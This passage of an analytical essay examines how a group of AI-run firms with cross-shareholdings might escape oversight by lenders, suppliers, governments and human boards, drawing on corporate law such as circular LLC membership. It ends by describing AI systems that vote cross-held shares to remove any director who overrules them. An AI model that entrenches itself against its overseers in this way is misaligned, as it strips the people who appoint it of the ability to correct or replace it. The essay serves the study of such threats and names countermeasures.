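The firms could limit this influence by running their own copies of an openly released model, since the developer could not alter or withdraw those copies. They could also use models from several developers, but their votes would then be less alike, and they would again need promises or larger stakes.

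### What would replace the bank

A Japanese main bank lost its power over a company's managers once the company no longer needed its loans. The AI-run businesses of 2026 lose money and depend on funders who can shut them down. A group of AI-run firms would have to become profitable before it could ignore its lenders.

A profitable group could finance itself, and a member in trouble could borrow from the other ten. Those ten would then be both its lenders and its main shareholders, so they could supervise it at least as closely as a main bank did. But they would do so to protect their own loans and trade. The people with 48% could hope that the ten would remove managers who lost money, but not managers who kept the group strong and paid no dividends.

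Suppliers could take over part of the bank's role. Email providers cut off Qwen during a three-day test, and all twelve sales in Andon Labs' test came through Google's advertising service. An AI-run firm also needs computing power, electricity and a model. A supplier of any of these could stop the firm within days, whereas Sumitomo Bank took years to replace Mazda's president.

This check works only if the group has outside suppliers with some reason to use it. If the eleven firms owned their data centres and power plants, they would be close to Critch's production web, and few outsiders could withhold anything the firms needed.

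AI-run firms would also lack the check that human employees provide. Sumitomo Bank, for example, needed employees' cooperation at Mazda. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on human work, and that this protection weakens as AI systems replace it. But Japanese employees often supported their managers against outsiders, as they did at Nippon Broadcasting, and a bidder for an AI-run firm would not have to win over a hostile workforce.

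Governments did more than lenders to limit the Japanese groups, by breaking up the zaibatsu and capping bank shareholdings. LoPucki doubts that governments could control companies run by algorithms. Such a company could re-register in another country or state without moving its operations, and most governments do not know who controls the companies they register.

These difficulties are greater for a secret shell company than for eleven large firms with public shareholders. The large firms have known assets and customers. As a condition of doing business in its country, a government could limit their stakes in one another or cancel the votes those stakes carry, wherever the firms were registered. It is less certain that a government would want to do this. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

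### The human directors

An AI system cannot be a director in Japan, where the Companies Act bars even another company from the role. Delaware also requires each director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Each firm's human board would appoint its AI system and could withdraw the system's authority. The group would use its 52% to re-elect these boards, so the block would first protect the people who appoint the AI systems, as it protected company presidents in Japan.

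LoPucki disputes that this rule keeps people in charge. Delaware allows a company's certificate of incorporation to give the board's powers to someone else. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provides that it has no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, manages it. The state accepted the document. A court might still object if someone challenged the arrangement, since accepting a filing is not a ruling that it is valid.

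An established firm would need its shareholders' approval to abolish its board, but the other ten firms could supply 52% of the votes. The people holding the remaining 48% would then have no human directors to sue. LoPucki notes that under a model law used in many American states, whoever takes over the board's powers also takes on the directors' liability. The party taking over could be a shell company with no money to pay damages.

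Other companies might have no human owners. Bayern (2015), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that a contract can give legal force to an algorithm's decisions. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can write most of its rules. A founder sets up an LLC, adopts an agreement that the company will act as the algorithm decides, transfers the necessary property to the company and then leaves it.

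The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replies that the founder can create two LLCs and make each a member of the other before leaving both, so that each still has a member without having a human owner. Bayern notes that American corporate law cancels such circular votes because they would entrench the existing board, while the typical LLC statute has no such rule.

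Bayern's pair of companies goes further than any keiretsu because it has no outside shareholders to object. It therefore needs a founder willing to give the capital away. A firm that sells shares to the public has owners who expect a vote, and it would need something like the 52% block to outvote them.

LoPucki also explains how an algorithm could control a company that keeps its human directors. If the algorithm controls the voting shares, it can elect people to the board, tell them what to do and replace anyone who refuses. The law requires directors to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, but LoPucki observes that shareholders commonly dominate them.

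Among the eleven firms, this could happen without a single controlling owner. Directors may come to follow their AI system's advice routinely, especially as the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. If the directors of all eleven firms also let their AI systems vote the shares each firm holds in the other ten, those systems will cast 52% of the votes in every firm. If a director then overruled the AI system at one firm, the systems at the other ten could vote that director out at the next election.

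If AI systems decided how to vote the shares that the firms hold in each other, the block would protect those systems from the people who had appointed them. LoPucki does not make this argument about cross-shareholdings, but it follows from the same power to replace directors. The boards could prevent this protection by having people decide how to vote the shares, even if AI systems decided everything else.
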